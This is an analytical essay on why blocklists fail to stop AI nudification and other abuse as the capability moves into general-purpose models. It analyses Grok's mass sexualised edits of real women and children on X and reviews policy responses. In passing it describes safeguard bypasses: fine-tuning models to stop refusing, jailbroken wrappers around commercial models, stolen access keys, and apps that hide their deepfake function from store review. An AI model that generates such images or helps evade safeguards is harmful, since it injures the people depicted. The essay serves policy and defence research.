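# Why keyword and domain blocklists fail when harmful capabilities move into general-purpose AI models

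## What a blocklist can see and what it needs in order to work

A blocklist is a list of names, web addresses or words that a system refuses to serve, show or accept. Schools, employers, internet providers, app stores and parents use blocklists, as do courts and governments that want to keep people away from pirated films, gambling or child abuse material. Once someone finds a harmful service and adds its name to the list, software blocks any request for that name.

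Artificial intelligence strains this arrangement because a harmful capability no longer needs its own service. The clearest example is nudification, the use of AI to make a clothed person in a photo appear nude or sexualised. The result is a form of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which covers sexual images, real or AI-made, that someone creates or shares without the consent of the person shown. People who wanted such a picture used to need a single-purpose app, meaning an app or site whose main use is the harmful one, and these are easy to put on a blocklist. Now an image tool with many legitimate uses may be able to make the same picture. Students who want a finished essay and fraudsters who want a convincing email can likewise now choose between a specialised service and an ordinary chatbot.

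Whether a blocklist can handle this depends on the data it checks, which varies a good deal by type of list.

### Domain blocks

A domain block is a rule that stops devices on a network from reaching a named website. It usually acts on the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, which turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a server. *Mandated DNS Blocking* (Gahnberg, 2026), a guide for lawyers from the non-profit Internet Society, explains the process. The device sends the name to a resolver, a server that normally belongs to the internet provider or the school. The resolver queries a chain of other servers, from the root of the naming system down through ".com", until one of them returns the address. If a block is in force, the resolver checks the name against a list of blocked names before it completes the lookup. If the name is on the list, the resolver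 withholds the site's address and returns a false answer, which may be the address of a warning page, a message that no such name exists, or a plain error.

A DNS block acts before the device has requested any page. The resolver receives "example.com" and nothing after the slash, so it can't distinguish between a site's pages or users and must block the whole domain or none of it. Blocking a domain also blocks everything beneath it, as Aaron (2026) explains in *DNS Blocking Revisited*, written on behalf of the security committee of ICANN, the body that coordinates the naming system. The content stays online, and the block affects only people whose resolver uses the list. According to Aaron, about 21% of users worldwide rely on public resolvers, so a list used only by internet providers misses a sizeable share of people.

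Network filters can also read a site's name in the greeting a device sends to open an encrypted connection. Most web traffic is now encrypted, but this greeting usually carries the name in plain text. *Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations*, a working draft by Campling, Vixie and colleagues (2026), describes how network operators came to depend on it. They used to read the certificate with which a server proves its identity, but a newer version of the encryption protocol hid the certificate, so they switched to the greeting.

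Now the name is disappearing as well. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) sets out a standard for encrypting the greeting. Someone watching the network can still tell which service provider a device is connecting to, but not which of the provider's sites, and one hosting company may serve thousands. Campling and colleagues expect that operators with a legal duty to block may fall back on numerical addresses, which unrelated sites often share. Their draft comes partly from people with a stake in filtering (two work at the security supplier Broadcom and another at the UK Safer Internet Centre, which advises schools), so one might discount its gloomier passages. But Rescorla and colleagues, who wrote their standard to protect privacy, agree on the technical point that the name in the greeting is the main explicit signal an observer has left in shared hosting.

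### Filters on school and home devices

A URL filter checks the full web address, including the part that identifies a single page. A category filter sorts addresses into classes such as gambling or pornography and blocks by class. Both are more precise than a domain block if they can read the full address. Encryption hides everything in the address except the site's name.

*Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering* (Barnes, Cooper and colleagues, 2016), a paper for the Internet Architecture Board, describes two options for filtering encrypted traffic. The filter can use cruder information, such as the server's numerical address. Or the administrator can install a certificate that makes the device trust the filter, which then decrypts the traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again. A school can do that on laptops it owns, but it has much less scope to do so on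 a pupil's own phone. Software on the device itself is better placed, since it can potentially inspect a whole exchange from end to end, and the paper concludes that filtering should happen there whenever possible. But this requires the cooperation of whoever controls the device, which is easy to get for a primary school's tablets and harder to get from an adult who wants the blocked material.

The Department for Education's *Filtering and monitoring* standard requires every school in England to use blocklists of illegal websites from the Internet Watch Foundation, which works against child abuse imagery, and from a police counter-terrorism unit. The lists must be set up so that nobody at the school, including administrators, can switch them off. Schools then add their own categories. But the department cautions that a filter might not pick up content inside mobile apps, and it tells schools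 that use such apps to install monitoring software on the devices. This software records what pupils do but doesn't stop them.

An app that alters photographs sends the picture to its own server, which returns the result over the same encrypted connection. Without decrypting that connection, a filter can detect that a phone exchanged data with a server, but not what the data contained. If the server passes the picture on to a model at another company, that transfer takes place between data centres and never crosses the school's network. Decrypting the traffic does not always help either. *Appropriate Filtering for Education settings* (SWGfL, 2026), guidance from the online-safety charity that helps run the UK Safer Internet Centre, cautions that processing in the cloud or on the device may limit what a filter can do once a user has given an app permission to use the camera or photo library.

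A blocklist also cannot cover text and pictures that a model composes on the spot, because no one can have listed or categorised them beforehand. The UK Safer Internet Centre's *Appropriate Filtering and Monitoring* therefore calls for filters that analyse content as it appears, including AI-generated content, rather than relying only on addresses and categories. SWGfL also advises schools to assess the safety features of each AI system before deciding whether to approve it. This is sensible advice, but once a school has approved a chatbot, the company that runs it does much of the work of refusing harmful requests, and the school's own list plays little further part.

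### Keyword filters

A keyword filter rejects any search, prompt or page that contains a listed word. It compares strings of letters, so it has to run where the text is readable: on the device, in the search engine, or inside the service that receives the prompt. Network operators who cannot decrypt traffic cannot read search terms or page addresses.

Words also vary more than domain names. The Department for Education tells schools to check whether their filter recognises common misspellings, abbreviations and other languages, and to keep safe search, the search engine's own filter, locked on. It expects staff to report any spelling that lets restricted material through, so a word list evidently needs constant updating. Even a complete list would not be enough, because the harm in a nudification request lies in the photograph and the missing consent, and a filter that reads only text has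 access to neither. A request to change the clothing in a picture has the same wording whether the picture shows the user or a classmate.

### App store review and search

App stores can inspect more than a network can. Before an app goes on sale, the store reviews its software, name, description and age rating. Afterwards, the store can limit what its search function returns or take the app down. Review and search are separate controls, so one can fail without the other. The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, found more than 100 nudification apps on sale in Apple's and Google's stores in January 2026. It then tested the stores' search functions from new accounts for *Dangerous by Design*.

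App store reviewers examine an app as the developer submits it, but an app that takes its functions from a server can offer something else later. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, reports that researchers found a network of more than 400 apps and websites that posed as innocent tools and showed a deepfake interface only after installation. The Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026) reports that apps kept working on investigators' test phones after the companies had removed them from the stores. Removing an app from a store stops new downloads, but it does not by itself shut down the server behind the app.

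### Two conditions

A blocklist works only if its target has a stable identifier, such as a domain name, a word or an app store entry, and most of what that identifier covers is harmful.

"Stable" here means stable relative to how fast the list is updated. Phishing sites, which imitate banks and shops to steal passwords, are short-lived by design, yet lists of dangerous domains are among the most successful blocklists. According to Aaron, all major email providers use them and most internet users benefit from them. They work partly because they are updated quickly and partly because users don't want to reach a phishing site, so they have no reason to evade the filter. People who use nudification sites, however, are looking for the service, and the victim is someone else. A listed site can move to a new domain name, as Barnes and colleagues point out, and its customers have every reason to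 follow it.

Blocking an identifier that covers mostly harmless things can do a lot of damage. Domain Name Wire's *Report urges caution on governments' use of DNS blocking* (2025) describes how Italy's anti-piracy programme blocked Google Drive by mistake, and how the US government took down an entire website, with thousands of subdomains used by individuals and businesses, because of the content on one of them. The US case was a takedown rather than a block at a resolver, but the same reasoning applies. Gahnberg makes the general point about social networks and cloud services, where millions of unrelated users may depend on one domain name.

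A single-purpose nudification site meets both conditions fairly well. It needs a name that customers can find again, and blocking that name does little harm to anyone else. AI now offers several other ways to deliver the same capability, and each fails at least one of the conditions.

A **general assistant** is a chatbot or image tool, run by a company, that does many tasks, most of them harmless. Its identifier is very stable, but its purpose is not mostly harmful. People used Grok to undress women in photographs on the social network X, but blocking Grok's address would also block a great deal of ordinary conversation. App stores face the same problem. The Tech Transparency Project found 135 nudification apps that its test accounts for a 13-year-old could reach, with 5.5 billion combined downloads, an average of about 41 million each. It seems unlikely that so many people downloaded them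 to undress somebody. Presumably many of these apps are popular photo and video tools that can also be used for nudification, and a store that removed them would remove their other uses too.

An **open-weight model** is one that anyone can download and run on their own machine, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are available. Running the downloaded model requires no network requests, so a network blocklist has no identifier to match. A blocklist can include the address of the download page, but other people can host copies elsewhere, and blocking a large model library would also block its harmless models.

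**Fine-tuning** is further training that changes what an existing model does or refuses to do, so a model's name is not a reliable guide to its behaviour. Someone can take a well-known model that refuses sexual requests, train it to stop refusing, and publish the result under a name that is on no blocklist. Blocking the original's name would miss the altered version and block everyone who uses the original for something else.

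A **front-end app** has its own name and design but passes its users' requests to a model made by someone else. An operator who loses the name can put another in front of the same model, so the identifier that a store or school can list is not stable. The model company's address is stable, but blocking it would also block all the company's harmless customers. Unlike the school, the model company receives the requests themselves. It is a chokepoint, a service that many users or operators must pass through, as are app stores, web hosts and payment companies. Barnes and colleagues concluded in 2016, without considering AI, that the best way to block a service is to disable it at the server, but an open-weight model on a private computer has no such server.

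### A simple measure of what a block achieves

The effect of a block depends on two quantities. Coverage is the share of harmful use that passes through the places where a safeguard can act. Displacement is the movement of blocked users or operators to another tool or site, and for the purpose of calculation it is the share of blocked use that resumes elsewhere. Then:

**reduction in harm = coverage × (1 − displacement)**

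Suppose, as an invented example, that people make 1,000 abusive images a month. A block with 90% coverage stops 900 of them. If displacement is 30%, people make 270 of those 900 with another tool, so the block prevents 630, a 63% reduction. With 30% coverage and 80% displacement, the block stops 300 images, but people make 240 of them with another tool, so it prevents 60, a 6% reduction.

The reduction in harm is coverage multiplied by the share of blocked harm that is not displaced, so improving one does not make up for a poor value of the other. If coverage in the weak case rose to 90% while displacement stayed at 80%, harm would fall by only 18%. If displacement dropped to 30% while coverage stayed at 30%, harm would fall by 21%.

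The formula rests on two assumptions. The first is that the block stops everything it covers, which overstates the list's effect. If the filter misses some of that material, the formula needs another multiplier for the failure rate. The second is that an image made with the replacement tool does as much harm as the image it replaces. It could do less harm if the replacement tool's pictures are less convincing, or more if the tool has no safeguards.

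An unstable identifier mainly raises displacement, because the operator can reopen under a new name and customers can follow, though researchers have had to measure case by case how many do. A model that runs on the user's own machine lowers coverage, because its use passes through no point where a list can act. A general assistant also lowers coverage, even though a school could block it immediately. If the school decides that it can't do without the assistant's other uses, it leaves the assistant off the list, and all harmful use through the assistant is uncovered.

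That decision depends on over-blocking, the harmless use that a safeguard stops along with the harmful use. Over-blocking should be kept out of the formula because it affects different people, and there is no agreed way to weigh a lost chemistry lesson against a prevented image. If a fraction *p* of the use behind an identifier is harmful, a block stops (1 − *p*)/*p* harmless uses for every harmful one. A block on a hypothetical site where 95% of use is harmful stops one harmless use for every 19 harmful ones, while a block on a hypothetical assistant where one request in a thousand is harmful stops 999 harmless requests for every harmful one. The count overstates what harmless users lose, because many of them would find another assistant, but abusers could find another one too.

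In schools, over-blocking may also make pupils somewhat less safe. SWGfL cites a 2010 finding by Ofsted, England's schools inspectorate, that pupils behind "locked down" filters were more vulnerable overall than pupils in schools with managed access, because they had too few chances to learn to judge risks for themselves. The finding is old and concerns websites, not chatbots, but under statutory guidance, English schools should still take care that over-blocking does not unreasonably restrict what they can teach.

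## How capabilities leave single-purpose apps

Single-purpose nudification apps, the kind of tool blocklists handle best, were not the first way to make fake nude pictures and were never the only one. In December 2017, Reddit users made dozens of nude pictures of famous women with a face-swap model, software that puts one person's face on another's body. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that their forum, r/deepfakes, had more than 90,000 subscribers, and that after Reddit banned it in February 2018, many members moved to MrDeepFakes, a now-closed website that combined a library of fake videos with a technical help forum. The software of those years was hard to use and gave erratic results, so anyone who wanted a picture had to learn how to make one or find someone who could.

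DeepNude, a now-defunct app from 2019, let people make fake nude images without technical skill. It had more than 95,000 active users and worked only on images of women, because its developer had trained it only on pictures of women. Dedicated websites followed, where users upload one photo, perhaps from a yearbook or a social media page, and get a fake nude within minutes. Ding and colleagues cite the analysis firm Graphika's count of 24 million unique visitors to 34 such services in September 2023, and the publication Indicator's estimate that the market was worth more than $36 million.

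These apps and websites sold convenience, because most people couldn't run the software themselves. They therefore had names, customers and prices, which made them easy to add to a blocklist. Once a product that people already use offers the same convenience, there is less need for a separate app.

In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI gave its chatbot, Grok, the ability to edit pictures. Grok had been part of X for a year, and anyone could call on it in public by mentioning its account in a reply. On December 31, Musk shared an image Grok had made of him in a bikini. Huge numbers of users then asked it to undress women, and sometimes children, in real photographs. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis, reports that Grok posted 311,762 images of all kinds in the nine days before Musk's post and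 more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many.

### Four steps become one

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, divide the older way of making such an image into four steps. The user found a tool, usually an app, a website or a fine-tuned model. The user then obtained a photo of the victim and uploaded it. The tool generated the fake in private. To show it to anyone else, the user had to post it on a separate service. Each step took some effort or skill, and there was a gap between making the image and publishing it.

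On X, a single reply did all of this. Grok was already available in the conversation, the victim had often posted the photo there, and Grok's answer appeared as a public post in the same thread. *Grok Unleashed*, a study by Bouchaud (2026) for the non-profit AI Forensics, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those, the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. The 97.5% figure covers all kinds of requests, including many to check facts, but at least a quarter of the mentions asked for an image.

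A blocklist depends on people having to look for a tool, because a filter can stop them when they type its name into a search engine, tap an advert or open an app store. People already on X don't need to search when the tool is built into the site. The only address involved is X's own, which also carries everything else people do there.

Most general assistants shorten the process much less than Grok does on X. Ding and colleagues note that people have used ChatGPT and Gemini to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis, but those chats are private. The user still has to find the photo, upload it and post the result elsewhere, so the assistant saves only the search for a specialised tool. The same is true of Grok's own app and website. Combining all these steps into one public act required an image editor inside a social network. Because Grok's posts on X were public, researchers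 could count them, whereas nobody outside the companies can count what people make in private chats.

### What the counts measured

Several groups counted Grok's output over the New Year. Genevieve Oh, an independent deepfake researcher, analysed one day of it for a Bloomberg article that The Star also ran as *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British campaign group, published a larger estimate in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). Conger and colleagues and Bouchaud also made counts, and Fontana and colleagues made another a few weeks later. The study designs differ considerably.

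| Count | Dates | Material | What qualified | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh, in The Star | 5–6 January | Images Grok posted in 24 hours | "Sexually suggestive or nudifying" | About 6,700 an hour |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | Random sample of 20,000, scaled to 4.6 million | Anyone in a sexual pose, underwear or swimwear, or with sexual fluids | 65%, or about 3 million |
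| Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | 525,000 images from 1–7 January, scaled to 4.4 million | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 images, not scaled up | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | 50,041 conversations in which Grok made an image | User asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok supplied it | About 3% |

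The estimates of 1.8 million and 3 million start from nearly the same number of images but differ in the share judged to be sexualised. The Times counted only women, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate included men and children. The Center's definition also covers people in "underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing", as quoted in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Musk's bikini picture would count under that definition but not for the Times, which calls its own estimate conservative.

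Sampling error is a minor problem for the estimate of 3 million sexualised images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the underlying table, in which 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images were sexualised. If the sample was random, chance could shift the total by about 30,000 in either direction, or about 1%. The Center's estimate that 23,338 of the images showed children is less certain, because it rests on only 101 images in the sample. Chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes by the AI tool that sorted the images would add to the uncertainty in both figures.

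A more serious limitation is that the Center didn't consider the prompts. Its total of 3 million pictures therefore combines edits of real photographs with pictures that Grok generated from a written description, and it includes swimsuit pictures that people requested of themselves. The total shows how sexualised Grok's output had become, but not how many people were victims.

Bouchaud's figure of 53% has a similar limit. A Google model classified each image by whether it showed a person in something like underwear or a bikini, and a manual check of 100 images supported its proportions. But the number of images rose so steeply on 31 December that the last two of the eight days Bouchaud covered may well have supplied most of the sample. The figure may therefore not reflect Grok's output before the surge, even though most of those days came before it.

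Indicator gives Oh's figure of 6,700 as the total for the whole 24 hours, but Bloomberg's article gives it as an hourly rate. The hourly rate is closer to the other counts. The Times estimate works out at about 8,300 sexualised images of women an hour, and the Center's at about 11,400 sexualised images of anyone, while 6,700 a day would be only about 280 an hour. If anything, 6,700 an hour looks low. Oh calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, which implies that Grok was posting roughly 7,900 images an hour, while the Times data give an average of 20,000. Grok may have posted less than usual on 5 January, or Oh's collection may have missed a large part of the output.

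The best-known comparison from this episode is between those 6,700 images an hour and 79 an hour at rival sites. The Star reported that the five other leading sites "averaged 79 new AI undressing images" an hour, which could mean 79 at each site or 79 across all five. TechSpot and heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* both treat 79 as the combined figure, but they are retelling Bloomberg's article, so they don't settle the question. Grok produced about 85 times as many images as the five sites together if 79 is the total, or about 17 times as many if it is the average per site.

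The comparison may also use two different definitions. For Grok, Oh counted images that were "sexually suggestive or nudifying", which could include a woman in a swimsuit. The wording for the rival sites is "AI undressing images", which sounds narrower. The article doesn't name the five sites, but 79 images an hour can hardly be the total output of the dedicated tools. Graphika's figure of 24 million visitors in a month is about 33,000 an hour. If one visitor in a hundred made a single picture, those 34 services would have produced more than 300 an hour in 2023. The most likely explanation is that Oh counted what the five sites displayed publicly, while nudification services mostly deliver pictures to customers privately. Grok was far ahead in public output, but neither ratio is a good measure of total output.

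Conger and colleagues compare Grok with MrDeepFakes, which held 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok generated more images than that within hours, though a video made for a pornography site is usually much more explicit than a bikini edit.

Fontana and colleagues used the strictest test. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which the user seemed to have requested and received a sexualised image of a real person. A human annotator reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. In 57 of those, the users presented themselves as the person in the picture, and excluding them gives 2.94%. Both the definition and the period changed between the 53% and 3% figures, so the fall does not measure improvement. X had also restricted the feature in January, after which AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) put the share of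 images showing people in minimal attire below 10%.

The studies largely agree on who the targets were. Bouchaud found that 81% of the people shown in minimal attire were women, and about 81% of the targets in the later study were feminine-presenting. In *Grok'd*, the Centre for Information Resilience, a British non-profit, examined 1,625 abusive requests and found that 72% concerned images of women.

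### Three routes out of the dedicated app

Grok is an example of the shortest route, in which a general assistant gains the function. A company adds image editing for ordinary reasons, such as removing a stranger from a holiday photo. The same model can usually alter clothing, so whether it will undress someone depends largely on what the company has told or trained it to refuse. ChatGPT declined when a tester for the Bloomberg article asked it to put real people into sexualised clothing. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) distinguishes harms that take specialist work to get out of a model from harms that a public model permits "out of the box", and uses Grok as its example of the second kind.

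A capability can also spread through front-end apps built on a general model. How often this happens in nudification is unknown. Operators of nudification sites say they use generative AI but don't name its provider, and Ding and colleagues know of no study tracing these apps to their underlying models. Researchers have learned much more about the models behind criminal chatbots, which sellers advertise on underground forums as tools for writing malware and phishing emails.

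*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of these chatbots. The researchers searched 13,353 listings posted on nine underground markets and forums up to October 2023 and found 14 commercial services. They obtained working copies of nine, mostly by buying them. To identify the underlying models, they read the source code where it was supplied and monitored the data exchanged with services that ran on websites. At least four of the nine ran on OpenAI's models. Two more appeared to as well, and another appeared to use an altered version of Meta's downloadable Llama 2. Across 212 services and projects, most of them free, the researchers identified only eight underlying models.

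The models in that study are several generations old, but newer investigations have found the same arrangement. In 2025 the security firm Cato Networks examined two chatbots sold on a criminal forum. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* reports that one was a wrapper around Grok and the other ran on Mixtral, a downloadable model from the French company Mistral. Sellers often market such products under the name of a criminal chatbot that closed in 2023 and ran on a different model, so buyers can't rely on the name to know which model they are getting.

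Sellers' claims about these tools can be false. Google (2026) investigated an underground toolkit advertised as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" and found that it ran on several commercial products, including Google's own Gemini. Google disabled the accounts behind it and concluded that criminals struggle to build their own models and rely on established ones. Google has an interest in reporting that it caught the culprits, but it had less reason to publicize that criminals had successfully used Gemini.

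Whether a provider can cut off a front end depends on where the model behind it runs. The Cato researchers pointed out that xAI could in principle recognise the Grok-based chatbot's requests and revoke its access. Mistral can't do the same, because the seller can run Mixtral on a private server. Even for hosted models, Google notes that criminals also trade in stolen access keys, so the account a provider shuts down may belong to a company that doesn't know its key was stolen.

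In the third route, the user downloads a model and runs it at home, with no intermediary. This is the oldest of the three routes. The face-swap hobbyists of 2017 used open-source software, and DeepNude and its successors emerged because so few people could use it. Today's downloadable image models are far more capable, and people have published thousands of variants fine-tuned to make sexual images of real people.

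Some cybercriminals prefer to set up a model themselves rather than pay for an application built on one. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched 16,106 listings on three underground forums for the names of "uncensored" models, meaning models that don't refuse harmful requests. Only 32 listings qualified. Twenty promoted applications built on such models, and in the other twelve, experienced users explained how to run one locally instead of paying for a criminal chatbot. The search would have missed applications built on ordinary commercial models, so it can't show which kind of application is more common.

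### Migration or added use

When a capability spreads to general tools, people who used dedicated apps may have switched, which is true migration. Alternatively, the dedicated apps may have kept their users while the general tools brought in people who had never made such an image before.

For someone who maintains a blocklist, migration from dedicated apps to a general-purpose assistant calls for a different response than new use of the assistant. Suppose people make 1,000 abusive images a month, all with dedicated apps, and a blocklist covers 900 of them. If half of that use, covered and uncovered alike, moves to an assistant that the list doesn't block, the total stays at 1,000 and the list covers 450. If instead nobody moves but new users make another 1,000 images with the assistant, the list covers 900 of 2,000. Coverage drops to 45% in both cases, but migration makes the list half as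 useful, while added use leaves it as useful as before and doubles the number of images. A school that watched only its filter logs might notice the migration, because blocked requests would fall, but it could not notice the added use.

To show migration, researchers would need evidence that use of dedicated tools fell below its previous trend as use of Grok rose. Image editing on X rose sharply on 31 December, and X began to restrict it on 8 January. If customers were switching, visits and payments to nudification sites should have fallen in the first week of January and risen again later in the month. Records that followed the same people from one tool to another would be stronger evidence, and even a survey asking Grok's users whether they had ever paid a nudification site would help. The comparison would also have to match the type of image, because a bikini edit is not a substitute for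 someone who wants a nude image.

None of the Grok counts can do this, because they are tallies of images or conversations. Oh's figure for the five rival sites comes from a single day in the middle of the surge, and there is no mid-December figure to compare it with.

The limited indirect evidence leans towards new use rather than people switching from dedicated apps. A fourteenfold rise in nine days, set off by a post from the site's owner, looks more like a craze than like existing users switching. That same month, the Tech Transparency Project still found more than 100 dedicated apps on sale in the two main app stores. Fontana and colleagues traced their 1,526 cases to 839 users, about 80% of whom appeared only once. The other 170 accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active users for a fifth. The researchers had only a sample of Grok's conversations, so some of the apparent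 one-time users had surely asked more often. Still, the pattern would fit a large group of casual users, for whom Grok's convenience was probably decisive, and a small group of persistent users who might have used a dedicated tool before and could go back to it.

Cybercrime may never have had much of a market for single-purpose AI apps. Hughes and colleagues studied more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, spanning more than 15 years, and found that criminals who took up generative AI mostly used mainstream products. Chatbots built for crime played a smaller part than their publicity suggests. The people who used AI most for programming were already skilled, and they mainly used it in place of reference material such as cheat sheets and code copied from websites. Beginners often got more from ready-made scripts than from AI. Forum posts show what people choose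 to discuss, which may differ from what they do, and these posts cover adoption only up to early 2026. But if the findings are right, a blocklist of criminal chatbots would have covered little criminal use of AI from the start.

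## Three positions on where safeguards should sit

If abusers and criminals increasingly use the same tools as everyone else, a list of specialised apps will miss much of what they do. People who work on AI-made NCII disagree about the remedy. Some favour enforcement, saying that app stores, advertising platforms, web hosts and payment companies have never properly enforced their own rules and should start. Others favour provider responsibility, in which the company that runs a model checks each request and answers for the result. A third group expects some abuse to get past every technical safeguard. They favour downstream action, which means putting more effort into punishing people who make or share the images, taking the images down and helping the victims.

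### Where each would act

Ding and colleagues drew on more than a hundred primary sources to map the technologies behind AI-made NCII. They found 11 kinds and sorted them into five roles. The map shows how little the three approaches overlap, but it doesn't support one over the others.

| Role | Kinds of technology | Approach that would act there |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets; generative models; the interfaces through which people use them | Provider responsibility |
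| Distribution | Distribution channels, such as social networks and deepfake sites | Downstream action; also provider responsibility where a chatbot publishes its own pictures, as on X |
| Discovery | Deepfake-making communities; search engines; advertising platforms; app stores | Enforcement |
| Infrastructure | Developer platforms that host code and models; critical service providers, such as web hosts and sign-in services | Enforcement |
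| Payment | Payment processors | Enforcement |

The map covers technologies, so it leaves out much of what downstream action involves, including the people who make the images, the schools they attend and the victims.

The map also separates three things grouped under the name "Grok": a model, a chatbot that gives access to it, and the social network where the chatbot posts. One model can have several interfaces. When X limited the chatbot's image tool to paying subscribers on 9 January, journalists found that anyone could still use the model for free through other routes, including Grok's own website and app.

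American state laws differ on which of these they cover. A 2025 Tennessee law applies to tools "designed for the purpose" of creating the material it prohibits, which presumably excludes general assistants. An Arkansas law of the same year could cover them, because it lets the state sue the provider or developer of image-generation technology used to make a deepfake if the company had no reasonable safeguards in place. Minnesota's 2026 law forbids anyone who controls a website, app or similar service from letting users nudify a picture, but Ding and colleagues read it as not covering the underlying models.

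### Enforcement at the chokepoints

Nudification sites are businesses that rely on companies in very different industries. They charge monthly subscriptions or sell coins that customers exchange for pictures, according to Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video*, and they find customers through mainstream platforms. Alexios Mantzarlis, a former Google employee who writes for Indicator, has documented these connections for much of the past two years. In late 2025, Indicator attributed the sites' steady traffic partly to the technology companies that still serve them, often at a profit. It had found more than 25,000 adverts for nudification sites on Meta's platforms that year.

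Apple and Google both prohibit nudification apps, and the Tech Transparency Project blames the apps' presence in their stores on a failure to enforce that rule. If that diagnosis is right, the poor record of blocklists is due to a lack of effort and is little evidence against the method, because a company that doesn't apply a rule hasn't tested whether it works.

David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, has tried going after the operators directly. In August 2024 he sued the people behind 16 nudification websites, and he later added more. By the time of his interview for Mantzarlis's *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (2026), two defendants had settled and 11 sites had shut, "at least in California". He expected default judgments, which courts issue when a defendant doesn't respond, against at least three others, and his office was still trying to serve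 papers on one more. Many operators conceal who they are, unlike Apple, Google and Visa, and Chiu wants companies "adjacent to and facilitating this trade" to do more. He said victims can rarely act for themselves because it is almost impossible to determine which website made a picture, and nobody can recall the copies once people have shared it.

In July 2026 Chiu sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). Eight were in Apple's store and five in Google's (TechSpot, 2026, *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting*). Three months later the Tech Transparency Project's test accounts could reach 135 such apps. Naming apps one by one is slow, so people who favour enforcement want the companies to do the searching. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked payment companies to look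 for sellers of deepfake NCII and stop serving any they knew of. In a second letter they asked search engines to steer users away from the tools and display warnings.

*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on deepfakes of members of the European Parliament, recommends turning these requests into law. App stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars would have to vet the businesses they serve. The brief also recommends "failure to prevent" liability on the British model, which can make a company liable for wrongdoing it didn't take reasonable steps to stop. Once authorities had seized a domain, search engines would have to remove every result for it.

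Supporters of enforcement acknowledge its limits. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* reported in 2025 that, after two years of moderation, lawsuits and regulation, some services had closed but the trade had proved "remarkably resilient". Shultz and colleagues want the European ban on nudification apps to cover the misuse of open-weight models, which may involve no store, advert or payment.

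This approach is harder to apply to general assistants than to dedicated apps. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, counts Grok among the nudification apps and objects that both stores still offer it. (Sherman, a campaign director at the women's group UltraViolet, also says Apple and Google earn $3.9 billion from these apps, but the Tech Transparency Project gives that figure as the apps' own revenue, of which the stores take only a share.) Removing Grok would also block its harmless uses, but a store can put pressure on the provider by threatening removal. NBC News reported in April 2026 that Apple had threatened to remove Grok over the sexualised deepfakes. Such a threat affects harmless users only if the provider defies it and the store removes the app.

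If this view is right, sustained refusal of service should reduce traffic to nudification sites as a whole, not just to the sites that companies cut off. Late in 2025, Indicator expressed "uncharacteristic optimism" that the effort might start yielding results in 2026. The European ban took effect on 2 December 2026, and Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the biggest sites were still reachable from at least two EU countries.

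That is weak evidence against the optimism, because there had hardly been any enforcement. Belgium, Austria and Croatia had not yet appointed an authority to police the ban, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), a summary of reporting by WIRED. But supporters can blame weak enforcement for almost any disappointing result. A fair test needs cases in which a company cut off a service, and a count of what happened elsewhere afterwards.

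### Provider responsibility

Only the provider has the request, the photograph and the finished picture together, and Fontana and colleagues argue that the harm becomes visible in that combination. A user may give Grok one picture of a woman and another of a costume and ask it to transfer the outfit, all without writing a sexual word. The researchers therefore want X to check whether an edit would sexualise a real person before Grok publishes anything. The check would cover the earlier posts in the thread, the user's request, any attached pictures and the output.

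This approach also involves a claim about blame. In *Sexualized images on X*, written for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh complains that X blamed users for their prompts instead of blaming its own safeguards. Fontana and colleagues also reject placing the blame on users. They found abuse of both celebrities and private individuals throughout the weeks they studied, and conclude that it results from the design of the service. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks of that kind. AI Forensics and the Center for Countering Digital Hate likewise focused on what Grok published. The Center left out the prompts, which makes sense if the company is responsible for whatever its product produces.

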